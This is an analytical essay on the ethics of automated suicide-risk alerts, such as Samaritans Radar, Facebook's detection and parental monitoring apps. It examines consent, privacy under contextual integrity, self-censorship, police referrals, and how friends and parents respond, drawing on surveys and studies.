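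Facebook's detection system shows how unclear these arrangements can be to the people involved. In 2017, a spokesperson said that users could not opt out, according to the International Business Times. One user told The Daily Dot that after her post, Facebook had notified friends she never interacted with. Facebook disputed this and said it contacted only friends who had reported the post.

| System | Person monitored | Recipient | Other people in the messages |
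|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Not asked; could opt out later | Agreed by signing up | Not asked |
| Facebook's detection (2017) | Accepted the general terms; could not opt out | None, according to Facebook, except friends who had reported the post | Commenters had accepted the same general terms |
| Parental alerts | Varies; a parent may agree alone | The parent agreed | Not asked, if the software scans conversations |
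| Nominated contacts | Chose the contact in advance | Agreed to the role | Not asked, if the software scans conversations |

Consent is clearest when alerts go to contacts the user has nominated, but a user who names a contact has not necessarily agreed to the scanning that triggers the alert. A good system would ask permission for both the scanning and the alerts.

### The argument from public posting

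Samaritans told The Register that people tweet "in the knowledge that they are visible to the wider twitter community". Together with the rest of its defence of Radar, this gives the following argument:

1. The post is public.
2. Anyone who posts in public accepts that anyone may read it.
3. The alert shows a follower only what that follower could already see.
4. So the alert needs no further consent.

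Three examples help in thinking about consent. One user has twenty followers and posts at 3 a.m. that they can't go on. Another is a famous singer with a million followers. The third has a locked account, which only approved followers can read.

The argument that posting in public counts as consent doesn't cover locked accounts, because their posts aren't public. Yet a locked account's followers may be better recipients of an alert than most, because the owner has approved each of them. Whether a post is public is therefore a poor guide to whether its readers are suitable people to alert.

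The singer accepts that anyone may read a post, and writes with journalists and strangers in mind. The person with twenty followers knows that anyone could read their posts but reasonably expects that hardly anyone will. A person can know that something might happen without agreeing to it. For example, a couple arguing on a park bench know that passers-by may overhear, but they haven't agreed to a stranger taking notes.

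Paul Bernal, a law lecturer at the University of East Anglia, told The Register that people sometimes say private things in public forums and that others should respect this. Sarah-Louise Kelly, who blogged for years about her depression and anxiety, told The Psychologist that she didn't accept that speaking on a public platform gives others permission to use what she says. She said she comes from a generation that "used the internet as a diary".

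People who post in public have agreed to be read, but not to have software estimate their state of mind from their posts and warn other people. Prothro's *Social Media Suicide Watch* (2025) makes this point by comparing such monitoring with therapy, where patients know who is listening and are told at the start when the therapist must tell someone else.

An alert doesn't give followers access to anything they couldn't already see, but it does make them more likely to see it. Samaritans (2014) advertised Radar as a second chance to see tweets that friends might otherwise miss. Suppose each of the twenty followers independently has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing the 3 a.m. post. On average one of them sees it, and there is a 36% chance that nobody does. If one follower then subscribes to alerts and opens four in five of them, that follower's chance of seeing the post rises from 5% to at least 80%.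 This increase is the app's purpose, so the charity could not claim it as a benefit and also say that nothing had changed.

An alert changes very little for the singer, because thousands of people see the post within minutes and most of the subscribers who get an email are fans with no way to help. The claim is most accurate for people like the singer, who need an alert least.

Some public tweets were also less visible than others. Responsible Data explains that a tweet beginning with another user's name normally appeared only in the timelines of people who followed both users. By flagging such a tweet, Radar could show it to a follower who would otherwise have had to look for it. An alert also labels the tweet as worrying, and a user who later deletes the tweet can't delete the email the follower received.

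A defender can still ask, as Practical Ethics did, why an app is any worse than a concerned friend doing the same thing by hand. If a woman uses it to watch the tweets of a sister she is worried about, it may be no worse. She needs no permission to read them closely, and a tool that helps her hardly changes that. But watching by hand takes effort, which people usually make only for someone they care about. Radar removed the effort, so the average subscriber was keeping watch on hundreds of accounts, surely including many they would never have bothered to check.

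Nobody needs consent to read a public post, and a follower who happens to see one may phone its writer. It doesn't follow that an organisation may scan millions of posts and tell followers which writers seem suicidal. Alerts might still be justified without consent, but their defenders would have to argue for that instead of saying that users have already agreed by posting publicly.

### Terms of service, opt-outs and presumed consent

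A platform can argue that its users agreed when they accepted its terms of service. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) examined the terms of 13 platforms. Most would take an adult between 15 and 30 minutes to read, and the longest, from TikTok and Reddit, run to about 7,400 words. The terms treat using the service as agreement, cover every purpose at once, and let users withdraw only by leaving. Only WhatsApp's terms gave definite periods for keeping data. The paper also cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them, and another 22% said they sometimes do.

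Kang and McCosker did not study sign-up screens or account settings, where a platform may offer more choice. But this kind of agreement is hardly informed, and it is not specific or easy to revoke. Celedonia and colleagues report that Facebook's users seem largely unaware of its suicide detection. Pendse and colleagues retell the story of a woman who mentioned suicidal thoughts in a private Facebook support group for separated and divorced women. Police came to her door at midnight, and she never found out how or why they had come. Samaritans could not rely even on terms of service, because the people Radar scanned had accepted Twitter's terms, not the charity's.

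An opt-out treats silence as agreement, which is fair only if people know about the scheme, have time to refuse and can do so easily. McKernan and colleagues recommend an opt-out for hospitals, where patients would hear about the monitoring when they came for treatment and would at least have the chance to refuse. Most of the people Radar scanned had no such chance, so their silence could not be taken as agreement.

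Opt-in consent is better than opt-out, but it can also be weak. Pendse and colleagues note that services often ask once, at sign-up, and then store the answer for a long time. Experts disagree about whether either method amounts to real consent, even in established schemes such as organ donation.

Presumed consent comes from emergency medicine. Doctors treat an unconscious patient because they can't ask, delay would be dangerous, and most people in that position would want treatment. A flagged person, however, is usually awake and has just posted something, so somebody could message them to ask. An emergency also can't justify the scanning, which has to cover everyone to find the few who are in danger. If 1 user in 1,000 is at risk, the other 999 are not in an emergency, so their consent can't be presumed on that basis.

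It is also unclear whether most people would consent. *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* asked 59 people who had attempted suicide about using search histories to detect risk. Forty thought it could be useful, 34 worried about its accuracy and 19 about privacy. One had no problem with it "as long as they did it right", but didn't want a SWAT team at the door. Respondents in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* were less enthusiastic about scanning Facebook posts. They saw possible benefits, but on balance did not agree that these outweighed the risk to privacy. Neither study's figures concern alerts to friends, so they are a poor basis for presuming anyone's consent.

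Crisis services sometimes send help without consent as a last resort. Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, does so 28 times a day on average, according to Pendse and colleagues. The principle is that suicidal people deserve help to stay alive whether or not they are willing or able to consent. This may justify acting without consent, but it doesn't mean the person has consented.

### What people need to know before they agree

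McKernan and colleagues say hospitals must tell patients and clinicians that suicide-risk prediction software can be wrong, monitors highly sensitive information such as psychiatrists' notes, might recommend actions that are not immediately apparent, and might prompt an intervention without a clinician having to act. They also want consent to expire each year, so that hospitals ask again as the technology changes. Yearly renewal makes sense for contact alerts too, since a user who agreed to software that looks for listed phrases hasn't agreed to a language model that reads their private messages.

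*Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer list, with ten items for the consent process in research that uses phones and wearable devices to monitor people at risk of suicide. Scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal themselves answered a survey, met for a day, and were then surveyed again. Twenty-four experts answered the first survey and 21 the last. An item passed if 70% of them agreed on it.

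In the last survey, every expert wanted researchers to tell participants whether their answers could trigger a response, including a breach of confidentiality, and who would have access to their data. Every expert also wanted participants to hear that they should not rely on the monitoring to keep them safe. At least 90% wanted them to know:

- how often researchers would check their answers
- whom to contact in a crisis
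- that the technology could fail
- that researchers might end their participation without their agreement
- that a worrying answer would not automatically put them in hospital
- what researchers would tell them and others if they broke confidentiality.

The warning not to rely on monitoring may matter even more for contact alerts. Someone who knows that their friends get alerts may post and wait for one of them to phone. If the software misses the post, or nobody reads the email, the person may take the silence as proof that nobody cares.

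Support was lowest, at 76%, for telling participants what monitoring and interventions to expect. Some experts feared that people who knew the details would be harder to monitor and help. Contact alerts have the same problem, because a user who knows the trigger phrases can avoid them. But users don't need to see the phrase list to decide whether to consent. They need to know that alerts exist, what text the software scans and who gets the message.

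The panel had in mind studies whose participants have volunteered and can ask questions, and it acknowledged that it had not sufficiently discussed social media. But it also recommended that researchers have contact details for at least one other person who could help them reach the participant at a time of increased risk, which is similar to having a nominated contact.

### Whether asking first would miss the people most in need

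Supporters of alerts can reply that the people in most danger may be the least likely to agree. Someone who feels like a burden may refuse alerts for that reason, or may never open the settings page. Biernesser, Zelazny and colleagues (2021) report in *Automated Monitoring of Suicidal Adolescents' Digital Media Use* that adolescents disclose suicidal thoughts online more often than in person, so a post may be the only sign anyone gets. McKernan and colleagues, who support an opt-out, argue that waiting for people at risk to come to a clinic often means reaching them too late.

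*Transition from Depression to Suicidal Attempt in Young Adults* describes a project that sent direct messages, with a link to a questionnaire, to 12,486 social media users whose posts it had identified as suicidal. In the year to July 2018, 4,318 of them (35%) gave informed consent and completed an assessment. A request for permission to alert a friend might well get fewer replies than a questionnaire. Still, more than 4,000 people responded to an unexpected message without being paid, and the project reached them without telling their friends. These figures don't show whether the people who ignored the message were in more danger than those who replied.

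Prothro suggests asking for consent when the software flags a user. The software would show the user what it had found, then offer a helpline, the emergency services or a trusted person the user chooses. This would reach people who had never opened the settings page. The software would still scan public posts without asking, and it could do little for someone who ignored the message.

Alerting contacts without asking users first can also mean missing people at risk. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had used suicide hotlines found it hard to tell from public information when a hotline would send help without consent. Respondents named this as a core reason they could not be honest about how suicidal they felt. If contact alerts had the same effect on what people post, a scheme that never asked for consent would miss some of the posts it was meant to find. Nobody has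 measured whether it would miss more people than a scheme that asked first.

The reply also depends on the assumption that an alert would have helped the people who refuse it. Some may refuse because they feel worthless, and a friend's phone call might help them a great deal. But a woman who refuses because her former partner follows her account is acting on information about a recipient that the software lacks.

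## Privacy, surveillance and self-censorship

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies information technology at Cornell Tech, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that surveillance in public can violate privacy. Her theory, called contextual integrity, explains the complaints about Samaritans' Radar app better than the idea that privacy means secrecy. Samaritans defended Radar roughly on the grounds that an alert about a public tweet could not violate privacy, because the tweet was never secret. People who felt exposed by the app found it hard to say what they had lost.

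On this view, people keep their privacy when information about them flows by the norms of the setting in which they shared it. A tenant who shows a landlord their bank statements loses no privacy, because landlords normally ask for them. A friend who tells others about your troubled marriage does violate your privacy, although you told the friend freely. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five parameters:

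- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the rule under which the information flows, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "required by law".

A change in any of them can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. For example, defenders of street cameras say that any passer-by could have seen the same things. Nissenbaum answers that the transmission principle has changed, because people on the street can no longer see who is watching them.

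### One tweet as a post and as an email

Suppose a woman tweets at 3 a.m. that she is "tired of being alone", which was one of Radar's trigger phrases, and a colleague who follows her has signed up for Radar.

| Parameter | The tweet scrolls past | Radar sends an email |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | Samaritans, a charity known for suicide prevention |
| Recipient | Any follower who happens to be looking | The colleague, whom the charity asks to judge the tweet and perhaps help |
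| Type of information | A remark about how she feels tonight | A sign that she may be at risk |
| Transmission principle | She posts it knowing that followers may see it | Software picks it out without her knowledge, under the charity's rules |

The colleague might have read the same words anyway, but four of the five parameters have changed. The new sender alone makes a difference, because a tweet that someone scrolling past would probably take as a remark about loneliness looks like a warning sign when a suicide charity points it out.

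Contextual integrity starts by favouring the established norm, but it allows a new flow of information that would be better for the people affected, for values such as freedom and autonomy, and for the purposes of the setting. In medicine, for instance, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Whether Radar meets this standard depends on why people tweet about their distress. An email that prompts a friend to get in touch helps people who want their friends to hear, but works against those who want to say what they can't say to anyone they know.

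In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, law professor Diamantis argues that this flexibility makes the theory risky. A new technology has no settled norms, so whoever applies the theory must compare the technology with an older setting, and people will choose different ones. A tweet is a bit like both a remark to friends in a pub and something said in a support group, where the norms about repeating it are much stricter. Diamantis expects that if courts adopted the theory, companies with expensive lawyers would usually win the argument over which comparison to use. That is a good reason to be cautious about using the theory as a legal test. It matters less to someone designing an alert, who can use the five parameters to see what the design changes and then ask users how they feel about each change.

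### Visibility, labels and records

People who say alerts invade privacy may be objecting to the extra visibility of a post, to the label the software gives its writer, or to the record that somebody keeps. A design that fixes one of these problems can still leave the others.

The extra visibility that alerts create is mostly a problem when they reach someone who might harm the user. An alert shows a stalker when abuse would hurt most, a danger that Radar's critics spotted immediately, according to TechRadar. A correct alert is more useful to a stalker than a false alarm, so the remedy is to control who receives alerts, not to make the software more accurate.

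The label "may be suicidal" creates health information that the user never stated. SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* (2016), an article for technology lawyers, accepts that someone who regularly posts about hating work and the dreary weather has chosen to reveal their mood. This is much harder to say when software infers depression from the timing of someone's posts or the colour filters on their photographs, as one study of Instagram did, because the person doesn't know they are revealing it.

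Nissenbaum discusses a similar case, in which the American retailer Target inferred from shopping records which customers were pregnant. Target held the records legitimately, but the norms for shopping records don't necessarily cover pregnancy. Nissenbaum argues that inferred information needs norms suited to what it reveals. By that standard, an alert should be judged by who may learn that a woman might be suicidal, and that group is much smaller than the group who may read her tweets.

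The label adds little information to a post that announces an intention to die, but a lot to one about being tired of being alone. This objection therefore gets stronger as software gets better at finding people who hide their distress, even though their friends are the ones who most need to be told. A wrong label also gives the colleague a false belief about the woman's health, which she can't correct because she doesn't know about the email.

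Records of suicide predictions can cause harm long after an alert. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks warns that hackers could steal these predictions, or that companies could sell them to data brokers, lenders, employers and insurers. A life insurer might then charge someone more or refuse them a policy, even if the prediction was wrong. Marks describes these harms as possibilities and does not document any sales. American health privacy law restricts what hospitals can do with such predictions, but in 2019, when the article appeared, it did not cover most technology companies. Facebook said it never used its predictions for advertising.

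Deleting records quickly reduces this risk, but an operator that deletes everything can't tell how often its alerts are wrong. It would be better to keep anonymous totals of true alerts and false alarms, and delete the names and posts.

### Surveillance and the friend who notices

Surveillance means watching people systematically in order to act on what one finds, and Radar's scanning fits this definition. By contrast, a friend who notices a tweet was just reading, knows the writer, and will soon forget most of the other tweets they saw that day. Nissenbaum makes a similar distinction with shopping. Ten people each glancing into your trolley on different days doesn't affect your privacy in the same way as one party recording its contents every time.

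Calling Radar surveillance is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the app was wrong, because surveillance can also be welcome. A lifeguard watches every swimmer systematically, and most swimmers are glad of it. But swimmers can see the lifeguard, know what the lifeguard is looking for, and are no longer watched once they leave the beach, whereas most people whom Radar scanned knew nothing about it.

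Supporters of alerts can also argue that friends are meant to notice signs of distress. If a woman told a few friends in person that she was tired of being alone, they would be expected to ask about it. If she says it online, hundreds of other posts may push hers out of sight before her friends open the app. On this argument, an alert only gives them the chance to respond that they would have had in person.

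Some evidence suggests that people want their friends to respond. In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, 31 of the 44 people who answered the question said they appreciated support from friends on social media when they felt low. For *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people, 16 of whom had a history of self-harm. Many said that hearing from a friend meant more than getting a message from a platform. In the same project's survey, 66% thought it was helpful when a platform told users that someone was worried about them, but 51% thought such a message could make a person feel isolated or lonely.

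The argument that an alert repairs the feed, by showing friends posts they missed, works only if the user wanted that friend to see the post. In the *Public Opinions* survey, people also reported whom they shared their Facebook posts with. When describing their state of mind, 75% posted to friends only, 11% to closed groups and 11% publicly. When asking for advice or support, 65% posted to friends only and 29% to closed groups. An alert repairs the feed if a friend missed a post shared with all the user's friends, but an alert about a post in a closed support group reveals something the user had chosen to say elsewhere. On Twitter in 2014, the two cases were hard to tell apart because users could make their whole account public or private but couldn't choose an audience for each tweet.

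### What people think of profiling for depression

The *Public Opinions* survey is mainly about whether people accept software that looks for depression in their posts. Between February and October 2018, 183 British social media users aged 16 or over responded. The researchers advertised the survey partly through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough that they thought about seeking help. The survey described software that could work out from Facebook posts whether a user was depressed, so that charities could show that person adverts for their services.

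Among about 160 respondents, 60% supported the idea in general if the software worked well. Only 44% would consent to the analysis of their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable with it if nobody had asked for their explicit consent.

Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They tended to agree that they would worry about their privacy (3.91 on average) and that the software might out people as having depression (3.73), but also that it could find people who struggle to seek help (3.58). They were less comfortable with a human analysing their posts (2.25) than with a computer (2.68), which is a problem for designers because human review is one of the best ways to reduce false alarms.

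The answers may have been more negative because, in March 2018, while the survey was open, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The survey asked about adverts, which don't alert anyone the user knows, so people would probably be less willing to accept alerts to their followers. But some respondents objected mainly to Facebook, and they might feel differently about alerts to a friend they had chosen.

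### Whether monitoring makes people stop posting

In 2014, some Twitter users said that Radar would make them censor themselves or leave the site. This is an example of a chilling effect, in which people stop doing something lawful because they think someone is watching. These statements show how strongly the users felt but are weaker evidence of what people did. Radar lasted only nine days, and anyone who stopped posting about their distress probably did not say so.

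Self-censorship is also difficult to measure, because many people post less when they feel low anyway. Of the 44 people who answered this question in the *Public Opinions* survey, 33 said they posted less and only five said they posted more. If despairing posts became rarer after monitoring began, it could be because users were afraid of being monitored, felt better, or felt worse.

Marchant and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence on whether people change what they post. In 2022 they surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm and most of whom were aged 16 to 24. They asked about 2019, when several platforms introduced stricter rules on self-harm content and began to blur or remove more of it. About 10% of respondents said this had changed what they posted, and 79% thought such restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. One interviewee described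 people using coded spellings to avoid review. These people are still posting, but software that looks for listed phrases will miss their posts.

That 10% is lower than the reaction to Radar might suggest, but it is a poor guide to the effect of contact alerts. Respondents had to remember a change from three years earlier, and people who had left social media because of it were less likely to see the survey. Having a post removed is also very different from having a colleague learn that you may be suicidal.

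Research on government surveillance has found clearer changes in behaviour. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, summarise several studies which found that, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government. But these studies measured reading and searching, and people may fear a government much more than a friend. The paper also cites a more relevant finding, that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians.

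People may also take their distress elsewhere, such as to an AI chatbot. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. The most common reason for using them, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Another 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional, including one person who worried that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

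Survey participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could reply to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or passed the person to a human. Those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference between these and replies that continued the conversation, so the people in most danger may be the least keen on escalation.

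None of this shows that monitoring drove anyone from social media to a chatbot. But an alert worries somebody the user knows, which most of these people were trying to avoid. Suggesting that users contact someone themselves may be a gentler way to involve friends. Participants whose chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report getting in touch with someone they trusted. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused this, but a suggestion lets the user decide whom to tell and what to say.

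Alerts could do more good than harm even if they cause some self-censorship. Suppose that 1,000 people post about suicidal thoughts and friends respond to 400 of them without alerts. The software flags half of the other 600, and recipients respond to two-thirds of those alerts, so friends now respond to 600 people in total. If 10% of the 1,000 stop posting, friends still respond to 540. Friends would respond to fewer people with alerts than without them only if more than a third stopped posting.

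These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the people who stop posting are no different from the rest. If they are in more danger, or have more helpful friends, a smaller drop in posting could cancel the benefit. People who stop posting also lose the comfort of writing about how they feel and any replies from people who have felt the same.

### When the recipient is the police

Someone who accepts alerts to friends may reasonably object to alerts to the police. Cheon and colleagues examine a related practice, in which AI companies find signs of danger in private chatbot conversations and report them to the authorities without being asked. The paper treats alerts to guardians, chosen contacts and crisis services separately, because these mainly lead to care, while a report to the police can become evidence.

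Cheon and colleagues follow a conversation through five stages. The user writes to the chatbot, software flags the conversation, staff review it, the company sends it to the police, and prosecutors or courts may then use it. The paper compares each stage with the original conversation, so that a series of small changes can't hide a large one. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic had detected the messages and passed them to the authorities to prevent harm, and they became the basis for a criminal charge. Cheon and colleagues argue that such a change of purpose needs its own justification.

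The proposed rules would allow a report only if someone's life or physical safety is in serious danger and a human has reviewed the facts. The danger should normally be imminent and have an identifiable target. Companies would also have to tell users the criteria in advance and send no more information than necessary.

For self-harm, the researchers recommend contacting crisis support or emergency services that can reduce the risk, and not involving the police. Suicide and self-harm are not crimes in most countries, and fear of coercion can stop people from seeking help. The researchers read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that only OpenAI limited police reports to risks to others. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not currently referring self-harm cases to the police. The other five companies' documents did not rule out such referrals, and none of the six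 companies said it would tell users after reporting them.

A false alarm about the woman's 3 a.m. tweet can do much more harm if it goes to the police than if it goes to a friend. A friend who phones and learns that she was quoting a song can forget about it, but a police officer may come to her door, have the power to detain her, and leave a record of the visit. Alerting the police therefore requires a more serious danger and stronger evidence. A tweet about loneliness might justify a message to a friend she has chosen, but it would not justify a wellness check.

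Cheon and colleagues exclude public posts from their analysis because people write them for others to read. But some of their conditions make sense for contact alerts too, such as advance notice and human review, neither of which Radar had. A friend or follower is not always a safer recipient than the police, because police officers have rules to follow and superiors who can discipline them, while a hostile former partner can do what they like with an alert. A frightened friend may also call the police, and people should know this before they agree to have their friends alerted.

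## What happens to the flagged person after an alert

A contact alert is meant to get someone who cares about the flagged person to talk to them in time. There is good reason to think this could help, since *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* lists social connectedness and family relationships among the major factors that protect people against suicide. Timing matters too, because the last steps from suicidal thoughts to an attempt often take hours rather than weeks, according to The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017).

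The article describes the kind of outcome supporters of alerts hope for. Zachary Mallory, a 20-year-old volunteer for an American crisis line, posted on Facebook about feeling suicidal. Mallory's boyfriend saw the post by chance, without a software alert, and texted. Mallory phoned him at 3 a.m., and he talked them out of a suicide attempt. An alert would make seeing such a post depend less on luck.

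The evidence is weaker for supporters' further argument that posts like Mallory's often go unanswered. In *Factors Associated with Assistance and Baiting in Response to Threat of Suicide* (2026), Phillips, Thakral and Mann examined 175 posts that their writers had labelled "Suicidal" on r/sad, a Reddit forum for people who feel sad or depressed. Other users offered help in response to 158 of them. Blue (2018), in *Males Find Specialized Support on SuicideWatch Subreddit*, describes research on men and boys who find emotional support in another Reddit forum, which then had more than 96,000 subscribers.

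But people go to these forums expecting to read about distress, so readers of an ordinary Facebook or Twitter feed may be much less likely to respond. A stranger's kind comment also can't replace a friend who can visit. Samaritans built its Radar app after learning of people who had posted about suicide, got no reply and died, but a few cases don't show how often this happens.

Friends who see a post don't always talk to the person who wrote it either. Alicia Raimundo, a mental health advocate from Toronto, told The Ringer that she once posted suicidal thoughts on Facebook. A friend reported the post to the company, then messaged her the next day to ask how it had intervened. Facebook hadn't intervened, and Raimundo was sad that nobody at the company had talked to her. The friend seems to have left that conversation to Facebook. When Raimundo and Mallory see a worrying post, they message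 the person before they report it.

### What parents did after an alert

The most detailed evidence on what recipients do comes from parents. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that uses AI to scan a child's text messages, web browsing and social media. The company keeps its algorithm secret, and nobody has independently validated the alerts.

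The children were 14 years old on average. Of the parents, 32% first learned of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm from the alert, and the rest already knew. Parents had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each since subscribing. About 70% opened the latest one within five minutes, much faster than anyone could expect people to open an email from Radar.

Most parents responded in ways a counsellor might advise. The most common responses included telling the child they loved them, asking questions to learn more, and acknowledging the child's feelings. Punishing the child, ignoring the alert and calling the emergency services were among the least common responses.

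| What parents did after the alert | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Secured dangerous items in the home | About a third |
| Restricted the child's phone or other device | Nearly a third |
| Reduced time with friends | Just under 10% |
| Reminded the child how good they have it, or how much their parents do for them | 4–9% |

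Evidence supports some of these responses. Securing dangerous items reduces suicide risk, and Burke and colleagues cite several studies in which young people whose parents monitored them more closely had a lower risk of self-harm or suicide attempts. Restricting the phone is more doubtful. It may keep a child away from a bully or a harmful website, but it also cuts the child off from friends, and the child may see it as a punishment for feeling suicidal and hide those feelings next time.

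On a scale from 0 to 4, parents rated the thought "We'll get through this" highest, at an average of 2.9. They gave "I am responsible" 2.5 and "This is my fault" only 0.9. The researchers report that self-blame was the thought parents endorsed most strongly, but a parent can feel responsible for a child without feeling to blame.

Most parents (62%) said the alert had improved their overall relationship with the child, while 35% said it had made no difference. 72% felt closer to the child, but about a quarter said the alert had damaged the child's trust in them. Parents may feel closer because they know more, while some of the children feel watched. Burke and colleagues suspect the damage is worse when nobody has properly explained to the child what the app monitors and reports.

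This doesn't show that alerts improve most families' relationships. The survey had no control group, so the effect of the alert can't be separated from that of learning about the risk another way. The children were not asked, and other research finds that many young people do not think these conversations with their parents go well. More than half of the parents started the survey on the day they saw the alert, before they could know much about its effect on the relationship.

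The sample also leaves out many of the alerts that parents thought were mistaken. The researchers used a screening question to exclude parents who were not concerned, then excluded another 73 of the 290 who completed most of the survey because they didn't report at least a little concern after reading the alert. This was reasonable, since the researchers wanted to study responses to a risk that parents took seriously. But the survey therefore provides almost no evidence about how a false alarm affects a family, or what happens when a parent wrongly dismisses a true alert.

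These parents may also have been unusually understanding. Over half had experienced suicidal ideation themselves, 22% had attempted suicide, and about three-quarters of the children had already received some mental health treatment. The figures are a poor guide to what Radar's subscribers would have done, because a parent usually lives with the child and can keep talking to them for weeks, while a Twitter follower who gets an email about an acquaintance knows that person less well and usually cares less about them.

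### Recipients who want to hurt the flagged person

Radar's critics feared that stalkers and bullies would use it to find people at their most vulnerable. It isn't known whether anyone did, but plenty of evidence shows that some people respond cruelly to suicidal posts.

In the study of r/sad, commenters encouraged the writer to die by suicide in 8 of the 175 cases, or about 5%, and suggested a method in 11. Seven of the eight writers encouraged to die also got offers of help. The forum is moderated and exists to support people, and moderators may have deleted other cruel comments before Phillips and colleagues collected the data.

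Earlier studies found far more cruelty. Mann examined newspaper reports of 21 people who threatened suicide in public and found that onlookers urged the person on in 10 cases. A later study of 152 newspaper reports found the same in 51% of episodes, and another found it in 11 of 26 online cases reported in the media. These figures probably overstate how often people behave this way, since a jeering crowd makes a case more newsworthy. The Reddit sample doesn't have that problem, but its commenters had chosen to join a support forum, so the rate among an ordinary person's followers could be above or below 5%.

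Posts on r/sad that drew more comments were more likely to get offers of help (a correlation of 0.22) and also more likely to get encouragement to die (0.21). Phillips and colleagues suggest that a larger audience raises the chance of any reaction. The same would apply to alerts. If, for example, 1 in 200 potential recipients would use an alert to hurt the flagged person, there is about a 5% chance that a group of ten subscribed followers includes at least one of them. With a single recipient the chance is 0.5%, and it should be lower still if the flagged person chose that recipient carefully.

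In the worst documented case of someone seeking out suicidal people online, Takahiro Shiraishi killed nine people near Tokyo in 2017. Most of them had posted suicidal thoughts on social media (AP, 2025). Japan sentenced him to death in 2020 and executed him in June 2025 (Vaid, 2025, *Japan hangs 'Twitter Killer' in first execution since 2022*). The murders led Twitter to add a rule that users should not "promote or encourage suicide or self-harm" (BBC, 2025, *Japan executes Twitter killer who murdered nine*).

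Shiraishi found his victims by searching, without receiving any alert. Both sides of the debate can still use his case, because the effect of an alert depends on who can receive it. An alert open to any follower would have spared him the search, while an alert to a victim's sister might have prompted her to ask where the victim was going.

Unlike an anonymous commenter, an abusive partner may know the flagged person's address, history and fears, and can make threats in private, where a study of public comments would miss them. The partner could also keep the alert and use it later in a custody dispute. These dangers are inferences from what abusers do in general, since neither the Reddit study nor the survey of parents looked at abusive partners, but they seem serious enough to plan for.

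### Clumsy and dismissive responses

Far more recipients mean well, but they can still make things worse. When Raimundo was young, a teacher she confided in suggested she was "crazy". Burke and colleagues cite studies in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents. Some fear worrying their parents or ending up in hospital. Those whose parents find out often describe the experience as negative. An unhelpful or dismissive response from a parent may raise the young person's risk and make them less willing to tell anyone in future.

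Parents in the MMGuardian survey reported little outright dismissal, giving low average scores to "My child is manipulating" (0.5) and "My child wants attention" (0.6). But they were describing their own behaviour, and a remark that a parent remembers as comforting may have sounded dismissive to a 14-year-old.

More parents stayed silent than were dismissive. About a quarter did not ask their child directly about suicide, although all were worried enough to be in the study. One possible reason is the mistaken belief that asking could put the idea into a child's head. An alert can include a sentence correcting this belief, and Burke and colleagues recommend that apps also teach parents how to start the conversation and manage their own emotions. The survey did not test such advice, but including it would cost the operator very little.

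Most of this research is about young people telling their parents, which gives them more control than an alert does. Someone who tells a friend about suicidal thoughts can choose the friend and the moment, and can stop if the friend reacts badly. A flagged person may first learn of an alert through an anxious phone call from somebody who already knows. Janis Whitlock, who directed a research programme on self-injury at Cornell University, told The Ringer that automated detection might startle people into deciding never to say such a thing again. That would add to the self-censorship that monitoring itself may cause.

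Recipients who don't know the flagged person well seem more likely to misread a post. Mallory often writes on Facebook about living with mental illness, and people frequently report these posts as suicidal even when Mallory intends them to be uplifting. Mallory hardly knows most of the people who report them. This is only one person's experience, but it makes sense that a close friend would recognise the tone.

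### Other secrets in the alert

A despairing message usually contains other private information besides suicidal thoughts. A teenager may write about a boyfriend their parents don't know about, or an adult about debt, an affair or an abortion. An alert that quotes the message reveals this too, possibly to the person the flagged user was hiding it from.

In the MMGuardian survey, parents reported that 13% of the children were transgender or gender diverse and about a fifth were gay, bisexual or queer. Parents could report only what they knew or believed, and other children may have said nothing at home. An app that reads text messages and browsing histories could reveal such a child's sexuality or gender identity to a hostile parent on the same day that it reveals the suicidal thoughts.

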